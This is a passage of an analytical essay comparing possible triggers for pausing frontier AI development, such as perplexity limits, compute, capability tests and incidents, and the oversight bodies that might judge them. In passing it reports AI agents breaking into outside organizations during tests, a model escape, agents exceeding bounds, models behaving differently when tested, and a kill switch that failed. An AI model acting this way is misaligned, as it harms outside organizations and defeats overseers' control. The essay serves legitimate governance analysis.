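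His fourth concern is that perplexity has an unknown floor, because no model can predict every token with certainty. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 would remove half. Evenly spaced limits would then permit a larger gain in ability each time, so later limits would have to be closer together.

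Microsoft quickly showed that companies could compare their models. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use its data. Suleyman called that access a special case.

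Scores can mislead when models use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 900 for each. If one tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the models score 0.9 and 1.0. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which divides the total by the file's size and so does not depend on how the tokenizer splits it.

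Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, which also noted that Pachocki had set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. In his example, Pachocki gives the kind of milestone he means but does not say how good a new monitor would have to be.

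Others welcomed the idea as a start. Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR urged other companies to publish their scores. A METR colleague, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

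Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of specific capabilities but had not named a concrete measure. He acknowledged that securities law might prevent the newly listed company from publishing its scores until its quiet period ended on 14 December.

### Amodei's waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei argues that stopping AI development outright is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He does want to slow down, and in September he estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment.

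In his review of the essay, Mowshowitz argued that the point about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves China out. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. If not, the case against pausing rests on the benefits of AI and Amodei's confidence in its safety, whatever China does.

Amodei set out five principles for legislation. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes them, the law would require:

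- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government authority to block models judged unsafe
- embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's
- a possible waiting period before a powerful new model helps develop its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further

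The authority to block a model would work much like a clinical hold. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the assessments and tests would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. Developers already test their models before release. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and keeps a separate policy of its own.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own 14-day trial. Freedom Bunker reported that a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away.

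The comparison fits best if AI becomes able to build its own successors. Even if a model could design and train the next one instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. The rule limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves, so one very large improvement could still occur between waits. Developers could also keep using their older models for research during the wait.

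The waiting period begins after every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has detected a danger, so a test that misses a problem cannot prevent the halt as it could under coordinated pausing. However, developers must wait even when the new model is harmless. Officials would need to use judgment only when deciding whether to extend the wait. US exchanges extend a pause in a single stock until the orders balance, and an agency would need an equally clear condition to avoid extending a wait indefinitely.

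### A ban, or a barrier to competitors

Some lawmakers find Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote on the day the essay appeared. Under a permanent ban, officials would not have to decide when to restart development, but they would still have to decide when a model in development was approaching the forbidden level.

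Other critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to an industry's advantage. Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, which oversees US brokers. He said both Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue US driving licenses, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

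Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a related objection to the November essay. He argued that the rules would apply only to companies that can afford large legal teams, so those companies would help write them and then keep others out. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but didn't discuss controlling the officials who could shut it down.

Alaga and Schuett had worried about the opposite kind of capture, in which developers lobby for weaker rules. Either outcome is possible, and testing and audits would cost a new company proportionally more than Anthropic. But some of Amodei's positions are odd for a company seeking protection from competition. Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws, and that obeying the federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A waiting period that followed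 Anthropic's own version would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would delay the leader more than companies still catching up.

Sacks accepted in 2025 that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but he said there was no evidence to justify the level of alarm. Since then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside organizations during tests, which weakens his claim about the evidence.

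His prediction of long queues is harder to dismiss, because an agency that could extend the wait would have little reason to hurry. A deadline like the FDA's 30 days for answering a sponsor whose trial is on clinical hold would require the agency to reply but not to end the wait.

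## What could trigger an AI pause

A stock index makes a good trigger because anyone can see it, it updates every second, no single trader can easily move it, and one company calculates it for everybody. It can still mislead, as it did on 24 August 2015, when out-of-date prices hid part of the fall. But the traders who would have to stop don't control the calculation, whereas an AI developer that would have to stop usually takes the measurement itself.

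The index also directly measures what exchanges worry about, a sudden fall in prices. No single number measures the risks of AI this way. The legal research institute LawAI (2025) advised a California working group to judge a law's definition of the models it covers by how well the definition tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how flexible it is. The table compares four possible triggers with the index.

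| Possible trigger | Can outsiders see it? | When is there a reading? | Can a developer distort it? | Is it the same for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock index | Yes | Every second | Not applicable, and a single trader hardly can | Yes |
| Training compute | Only with access to company records or data centers | Before and during training | By hiding or splitting training runs | Yes, if all count the same way |
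| Perplexity | Only for models that anyone can download | Throughout pretraining | Yes, by making a good model score badly | Only with shared test data and units |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Only if the tester publishes them | Whenever someone runs a test | Yes, by training the model for the test | Only with a shared test |
| Real incidents | Only if the developer or the victim discloses them | After the event | Yes, by not looking for them | No |

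### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers have to plan roughly how much they will use, so a regulator could apply a limit before the model exists. A developer could underreport the total, but an auditor could check it against the developer's chips and electricity use.

The main weakness of a compute limit is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁷ when the rule began. The 250-point circuit breaker of 1988 also went out of date, but it became too easy to trigger as the market rose, whereas a compute limit would become too hard to trigger. A regulator could keep lowering the limit,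 but only if developers disclosed their more efficient methods.

The rule would also have to specify which calculations count toward the limit. Developers often start from an existing model or use one model to generate training data for another. If a regulator counted only the final run, a developer could stay under the limit by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

LawAI recommends using compute as an initial filter for deciding which models a law covers, complemented by capability tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a rough guide to risk even without a formal threshold. A crude filter is acceptable because a harmless model it catches faces only some extra testing. Pausing the industry on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

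### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants to base common limits on perplexity, which measures ability more directly than compute does. Developers can also track it almost continuously during pretraining, which works by reducing a model's prediction errors. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective (2024)* gives some support for setting limits this way. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, fell below a particular level that was the same for all of those tasks. But the researchers could find that level only by testing models that had already passed it.

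Comparing companies is harder because they split text into different tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) objected in a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than they were.

The difference can be large. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a blog post by a company that sells an AI coding tool, counted 681 tokens for one code file on OpenAI's GPT-5 models and 1,178 on Claude's newest tokenizer. If an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model predicted that file equally well, and OpenAI's had a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, Anthropic's would have 0.46, far past the window where Pachocki expects new abilities. Measuring bits per byte, as Suleyman suggested, would remove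 the gap.

Three OpenAI employees replied to such objections that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting the scores was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, but Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company trying in good faith to reach a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. A single conversion factor would not work, since Playcode puts the gap at only about 1.4 times for English prose. OpenAI's own scores may not be fully comparable over time, because it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published graph does not correct for this.

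Few outsiders can check pretraining scores. Developers normally treat them as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Anyone can test a model with downloadable weights, but the developer of a closed model has to run the test itself or let in an auditor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset for all the leading companies, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

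A more serious gap, as Pachocki concedes, is that perplexity does not measure gains from reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much a perplexity limit would miss. He fitted a formula to 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It uses each model's release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

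Among models with the same perplexity, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed perplexity was about 52 percent as fast, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. A perplexity limit might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages or other text instead of code, which partly addresses the concern that OpenAI's choice of test data distorts its graph. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The companies he studied also had no perplexity limit, and with one they would probably put more effort into reasoning.

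Larsen and colleagues, writing for AI Futures Project, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that further training might produce an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could then build more capable systems without crossing the limit.

A developer could also make a capable model score badly on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but it might be unclear whether a company was cheating if it switched to an unusual tokenizer or trained its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

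They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Davidmanheim also thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate, but he considers a limit on pretraining alone insufficient.

### Dangerous-capability tests

Tests of a model's abilities measure danger more directly, but the abilities that matter most can be hard to test. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes two thresholds that came out of a workshop with 20 experts. A company reaches one of them when doing without AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. No company will lay off that many people to measure this, so the paper suggests watching indirect signs, such as how much code the agents write, whether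 they can finish tasks that take people weeks, and how useful technical staff find them.

The other threshold is the point at which AI agents could improve rapidly, with little compute or human help, until they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Nobody could safely test this to the end, so any finding would be a forecast. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A trigger needs a fixed test procedure and a pass mark, such as whether a model can break into a copy of a company's network without help in a set number of attempts. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

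OpenAI has suggested measuring safeguards as well. In a statement on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the first industry-wide threshold should concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, A News reported. An auditor could plant known examples of bad behavior among a model's actions and measure the share the monitors catch. Development would stop if that share fell below an agreed level. This might track risk better than testing ability alone, since a very capable model under close watch could be less dangerous than a weaker one that nobody can monitor. But the test would cover only the kinds of bad behavior auditors have thought of.

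### Real incidents

A pause triggered by an incident doesn't depend on a forecast. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could reasonably deny that AI agents could break into an outside company. The monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had a similar advantage because it could count deaths instead of relying on a warning sign.

An incident can trigger a pause only if someone discovers it, and often only the developer can. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing its own test records. If every reported break-in led to a halt, a company that searched its records carefully would have to stop more often than one that did not look. Imposing a longer halt when a victim or an outside investigator reports the incident first could reduce this problem.

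Incidents also differ in severity. A model that reaches a public chatbot through a configuration error has escaped its limits but done far less harm than a swarm of agents that steals credentials. Whoever writes the rule would have to decide in advance which kinds of incident should pause the whole industry.

### How often tests would raise false alarms

In a hypothetical example, five developers each run twelve tests a year for dangerous capabilities, and each test has a 2 percent chance of flagging a harmless model. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 percent. If one failed test stopped similar work at every company, as Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, all five developers would probably stop at least once a year because of a false alarm.

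Each time a monitoring board looks at a trial's results, the chance of a false alarm grows, so the board demands stronger evidence at each look than a single look would require. If an AI pause trigger relied on 60 independent tests a year, keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5 percent would require a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/60) per test, or about 0.085 percent (one in 1,170).

A stricter test for triggering a pause misses more real dangers. Suppose harmless models score 0 on average, dangerous models score 3 on average, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results under three rules.

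| Rule | Score that raises the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 2% false-alarm rate | 2.05 | 70% | 17% |
| One test, 0.085% false-alarm rate | 3.14 | 5% | 55% |
| Two tests, 2% rate each, and the model must fail both | 2.05 both times | 2% | 31% |

The strict single test misses more than half of the dangerous models because its threshold is higher than the average dangerous model's score. Confirming an alarm with a second test misses fewer dangerous models and causes fewer false alarms, provided the second test makes different mistakes. If a harmless model failed the first test because its training data contained similar questions, it would probably fail a similar test too. Developers could stop for a few days while testers ran the second test, which would cost much less than a full halt.

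The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one of the 60 models tested each year is dangerous. Compared with the strict single test, the looser one causes about 1.1 more false alarms a year and catches an extra 0.38 dangerous models. The looser test is better if missing a dangerous model is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. If a dangerous model appears only once in ten years, missing it has to be about thirty times as bad. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe would put the ratio far higher than that, but each false alarm would make the industry less willing to obey the next one.

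Real tests would not be independent. If all five developers used the same test and always got the same result in the same month, the yearly chance of a false alarm would fall to about 22 percent. But every developer would then miss any dangerous ability that the test could not detect.

### Whether developers would rush

The evidence for a magnet effect in stock markets, where traders rush to trade before a halt, is mixed. But AI developers would have as much reason as traders to hurry if they could keep whatever they finished before a pause. If a law exempted models trained before a certain date, companies would want to start their largest training runs early and might skip safety checks to finish in time.

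Under a shared pause, companies would also watch for signs that a rival's model was about to fail a test. If the rules had required the whole industry to stop once Astra was rated "Critical", OpenAI's preliminary evidence in August would have given other developers a reason to rush to finish their own models.

A common limit instead encourages a careful company to stop just short, because reaching the limit early brings no special advantage. If the limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70, the company might train a model to 0.701 and spend the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning. This would comply with the rule, but several companies might eventually have models just short of the limit and research that would let them go further. Any that expected a rival to cross first would have a reason to cross too, as in a market run.

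Some of this rushing is avoidable. A limit could cover all models regardless of when they were trained, which would remove the reward for finishing early. Testers could keep some tests secret and run them at unannounced times, so that a company would not know exactly how close it was to a halt. A compute limit could rise slightly every day instead of jumping once a year, so that companies would not all start larger runs on the same date.

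Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued against limits on models because research continues while the limits are in place. He preferred capping the compute that companies use or, as a second choice, making them wait before deploying a new model. A cap on research compute would leave a developer with less unused research to apply when the limit rose, but it would need much closer inspection than a limit on finished models.

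### Why a price can recover and a capability may not

Stock prices can recover within hours, as they partly did on 18 March 2020. A fall in a share's price does not by itself destroy factories or drive away customers, so buyers may return once they think the price is too low. Exchanges can also cancel the most extreme trades. A circuit breaker can therefore wait until prices have fallen a long way.

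A developer can reverse some gains in AI capability, for example by withdrawing a model that runs only on its own servers. But pausing does not erase what its researchers have learned or affect copies of a model that have left the company. Clymer and colleagues point out that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without assembling a skilled research team. A model that copied itself onto the internet might keep improving after its developer paused, and become extremely dangerous only after months or years.

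Progress can also build up during a pause and lead to a sudden jump afterwards, as Alaga and Schuett warned. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement by using them. By a rough estimate from Ivanov's figures, a year under a perplexity limit would leave models about 6.4 points below where they would otherwise have been, or roughly half a year of progress. If pretraining research had continued, a company might make up much of that difference soon after the limit ended.

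Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay does harm overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift a limit gradually or never. They add that almost every way of slowing AI has the drawback of allowing faster progress later. A company that moves its compute to safety research can move it back, and a company that delays deploying its models will have better ones to deploy later. They would support Pachocki's plan more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining.

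Because some gains are permanent, an AI trigger has to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so they treat each threshold as a deadline for having the safeguards ready. If a pause began only at the threshold, developers would have the dangerous system before they had started preparing the safeguards. Testing adds further delay, because a company that tests once a month could make a month's progress between tests. Its limit would have to be at least that far below the level it was meant to prevent.

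Compute can give the earliest warning, before training begins, and perplexity can give warning during pretraining. Testing requires a model that is at least partly trained, and incidents give warning only after something has gone wrong. Incidents could still help correct the other triggers. US exchanges must review their circuit breaker after some market falls that did not trigger it. Similarly, a break-in by a model that had stayed within every limit could prompt a review of whether those limits were too loose.

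## Who would judge, and what they would need to see

A test score or an incident can start a pause only after someone decides what it means. In a clinical trial, the monitoring board makes that judgment. It advises the sponsor that appointed it and sees results that the sponsor does not. AI developers have begun to accept overseers, but none of these overseers combines these features.

### A committee of OpenAI's directors

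The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are all on the company's own board. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee would become independent of management, it named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

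According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. A monitoring board cannot make its sponsor wait in this way. But company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests, so it depends for information on the managers whose decisions it reviews. Regular contact with safety and security staff gives it a partial check on what managers tell it.

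The committee also oversees the processes that guide development, but OpenAI explicitly gave it the power to delay only releases. The Hugging Face attack and the September escape happened during testing and training. OpenAI's announcement did not require the committee to make its disagreements with management public.

### Outsiders with employee-level access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees roughly the access its own risk-assessment teams have. They received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

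CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest tier, outsiders carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

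Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

These terms followed a dispute over control. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not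 worked with before.

OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters findings, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions remained intact.

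In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a smaller review of OpenAI's monitoring. One employee from each organization spent three weeks on it, according to METR's *Updates*.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself.

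### The accord's auditor and the planned standards body

At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord gives no clear instructions on how the reviews should work, РБК-Україна reported. A company could therefore name an evaluator it already had, even one that needed the company's permission to publish.

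Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a separate body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

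SAFA would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents and define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Its planners have not decided whether it should also test models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does, but some of the planners think CAISI lacks the resources to do so thoroughly.

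*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the US brokers' regulator. FINRA answers to the SEC, but SAFA would start without any government oversight. The companies had wanted a federal role, but the White House told them to find industry consensus first. According to *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026), they lack that consensus because Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

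| Body | Who appoints and pays it | What it sees that managers do not | Power | Public voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial monitoring board | Usually the sponsor | The comparison between treatment groups | Advises | Normally speaks only to the sponsor |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's board, from its own members | Little, since managers brief it | Can delay a release | No stated duty to publish |
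| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it, but METR takes no payment | Only its own tests and analysis | Advises | Publishes, with narrow redactions |
| Auditor under the accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Planned standards body | The three founding companies | Possibly its own test results | Sets voluntary standards | Undecided |

### What an AI board would lack

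An AI board would have no control group, because nobody can run the same company with and without its newest model. *AI Round-Up* (2026), from the law firm Fladgate, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. That total does not show whether newer models are more dangerous, since agents are also doing far more work.

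The nearest substitute is to give a new model and its predecessor the same tasks. Suppose each attempts 10,000, and the new model oversteps its instructions in 30 of them and the old one in 12. The rough test applied to the heart trial's deaths gives 18/√42, or about 2.8 standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But such a result shows only that the new model is worse than the old one, which may also have been unsafe. The comparison would also probably miss rare disasters. If a model caused one in every million tasks, there would be about a 1 percent chance of it happening in a test of 10,000 tasks.

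AI development also has no agreed outcome to count. Two clinical trial boards looking at the same data might disagree about what to do, but they would agree on how many patients had died. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that included its case on the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

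The greatest difference from a clinical trial is that an AI developer has no interim data hidden from its own staff, who build the model, run most of the tests and read the logs. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, so if the arrangement works perfectly, METR will know as much as Anthropic does. A trial board knows more than its sponsor, which is much of the reason the sponsor takes its advice seriously.

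Evaluators could recreate a little of this advantage by writing their own tests and keeping the questions secret. But hiding the results from the developer would make less sense than in a trial, because a developer that learned its model was dangerous could start fixing it.

An outside evaluator may also have to rely on what the company chooses to show. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the upper two levels are not yet feasible. For the companies closest to the frontier, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, which would give auditors more non-public information and make them rely less on the company's statements.

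Finally, most people who understand frontier models have ties to those who build them. Possible scientific advisers to SAFA include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk has proposed having competing developers test one another's models before release. The developers would have the expertise, but each would gain from a rival's failure.

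METR has reduced its financial dependence on AI companies. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It still needs the companies to provide access and tokens. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. Their long list of contributors includes three METR employees, so the case for independent auditing comes partly from people who work as evaluators.

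### What an AI board could borrow

A written charter would carry over easily to AI development. Before METR writes its findings, Anthropic has already settled which information it can redact, which protects both sides from arguments over an embarrassing result. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms across the industry so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor. For a pause, the charter would also have to list the findings that would lead evaluators to recommend stopping, and name the people who must receive the recommendation.

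Fixed review dates would need more adjustment. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual review would miss about three releases. The paper also notes that findings about a model go out of date faster than findings about how a company makes decisions. A board could therefore review the company's procedures once a year and each new model before its next stage of development.

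METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step towards regular reviews. It assessed whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of product releases. The companies still approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after serious incidents and letting an audit's conclusions lapse when their main assumptions stop being true.

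OpenAI's safety committee could use a separate analyst, like the statistician who prepares a monitoring board's data, because the people who now brief the committee are also responsible for the company's plans. Gomez and colleagues describe how an internal audit department could report directly to a company's board and, at least in principle, see everything. Using the company's own staff would expose fewer secrets than hiring an outside firm, but the staff would be less independent. SAFA's planners face a similar choice, because if SAFA both wrote the standards and ran the tests, it would have a reason to overlook weaknesses in its own standards.

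Members of an AI board would need more protection than members of a trial board usually do. РБК-Україна reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies. One measure under discussion would have company employees watch embedded evaluators at work. That would make it hard to hold the private staff interviews that METR proposed, since an engineer with doubts about a model might not voice them in front of a manager's representative.

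The companies' worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but also prevent evaluators from noticing the same fault at two companies, which the shared Covid-19 vaccine board could do.

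A duty to report disagreement would go further than METR's freedom to publish. In the AstraZeneca dispute, the public learned of the board's objection because its letter also went to a government agency. METR (2026) made its disagreement over Anthropic's February report public itself, posting its original and updated reviews with an appendix on how they differed. But an evaluator who is free to publish can also keep quiet to preserve a good relationship with the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report even when the public sees a redacted one. If the charter made that automatic, evaluators would not have to decide whether to risk the relationship by reporting a disagreement.

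### Advice or an order

People who favor a purely advisory board can point out that evaluators depend on candor. Anthropic's staff can speak freely to METR partly because METR cannot stop their work. If it could, managers would have a reason to supervise every conversation, and the evaluators might learn less. The board's evidence would also be much weaker than a count of deaths in a clinical trial, so the board would make mistakes, and a company can decline mistaken advice before it does harm.

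Publishing advice gives it some force. METR revised its review of the February report to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic was not obliged to act on this finding. The episode is a poor test of whether a company would follow advice to stop, because a badly argued safety case is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

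The case for a binding power is that AI companies have less reason than drug sponsors to follow advice. A drug sponsor that overrules its board must answer to the FDA. An AI company that rejects METR's advice risks bad publicity, but if it follows the advice it may fall months behind its rivals. A company is most likely to reject advice when it is under the most pressure, which is also when a mistake is likely to be worst.

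Without a specialist body, the decision may fall to a court. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by third parties. Mowshowitz, who described the request, was unsure whether the lawsuit had merit. A judge hearing the case would have to rely on experts chosen by the two sides.

Some lawmakers want a kill switch for shutting down AI systems. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would operate the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. A shutdown order also depends on working equipment. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it manually.

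Companies would also have a reason to seek control of any body that can order a pause. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging". If SAFA could order halts, its founders would have power over competitors who had no part in designing it. A government agency would be less vulnerable to company control but might know too little. People in the industry doubt that CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine the newest models, and to make up the shortfall it would have to hire from the companies or rely on their explanations.

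Even a capable regulator can stop work based on thin evidence, as the FDA did in 2003 when it extended its gene therapy hold to about 27 more trials.

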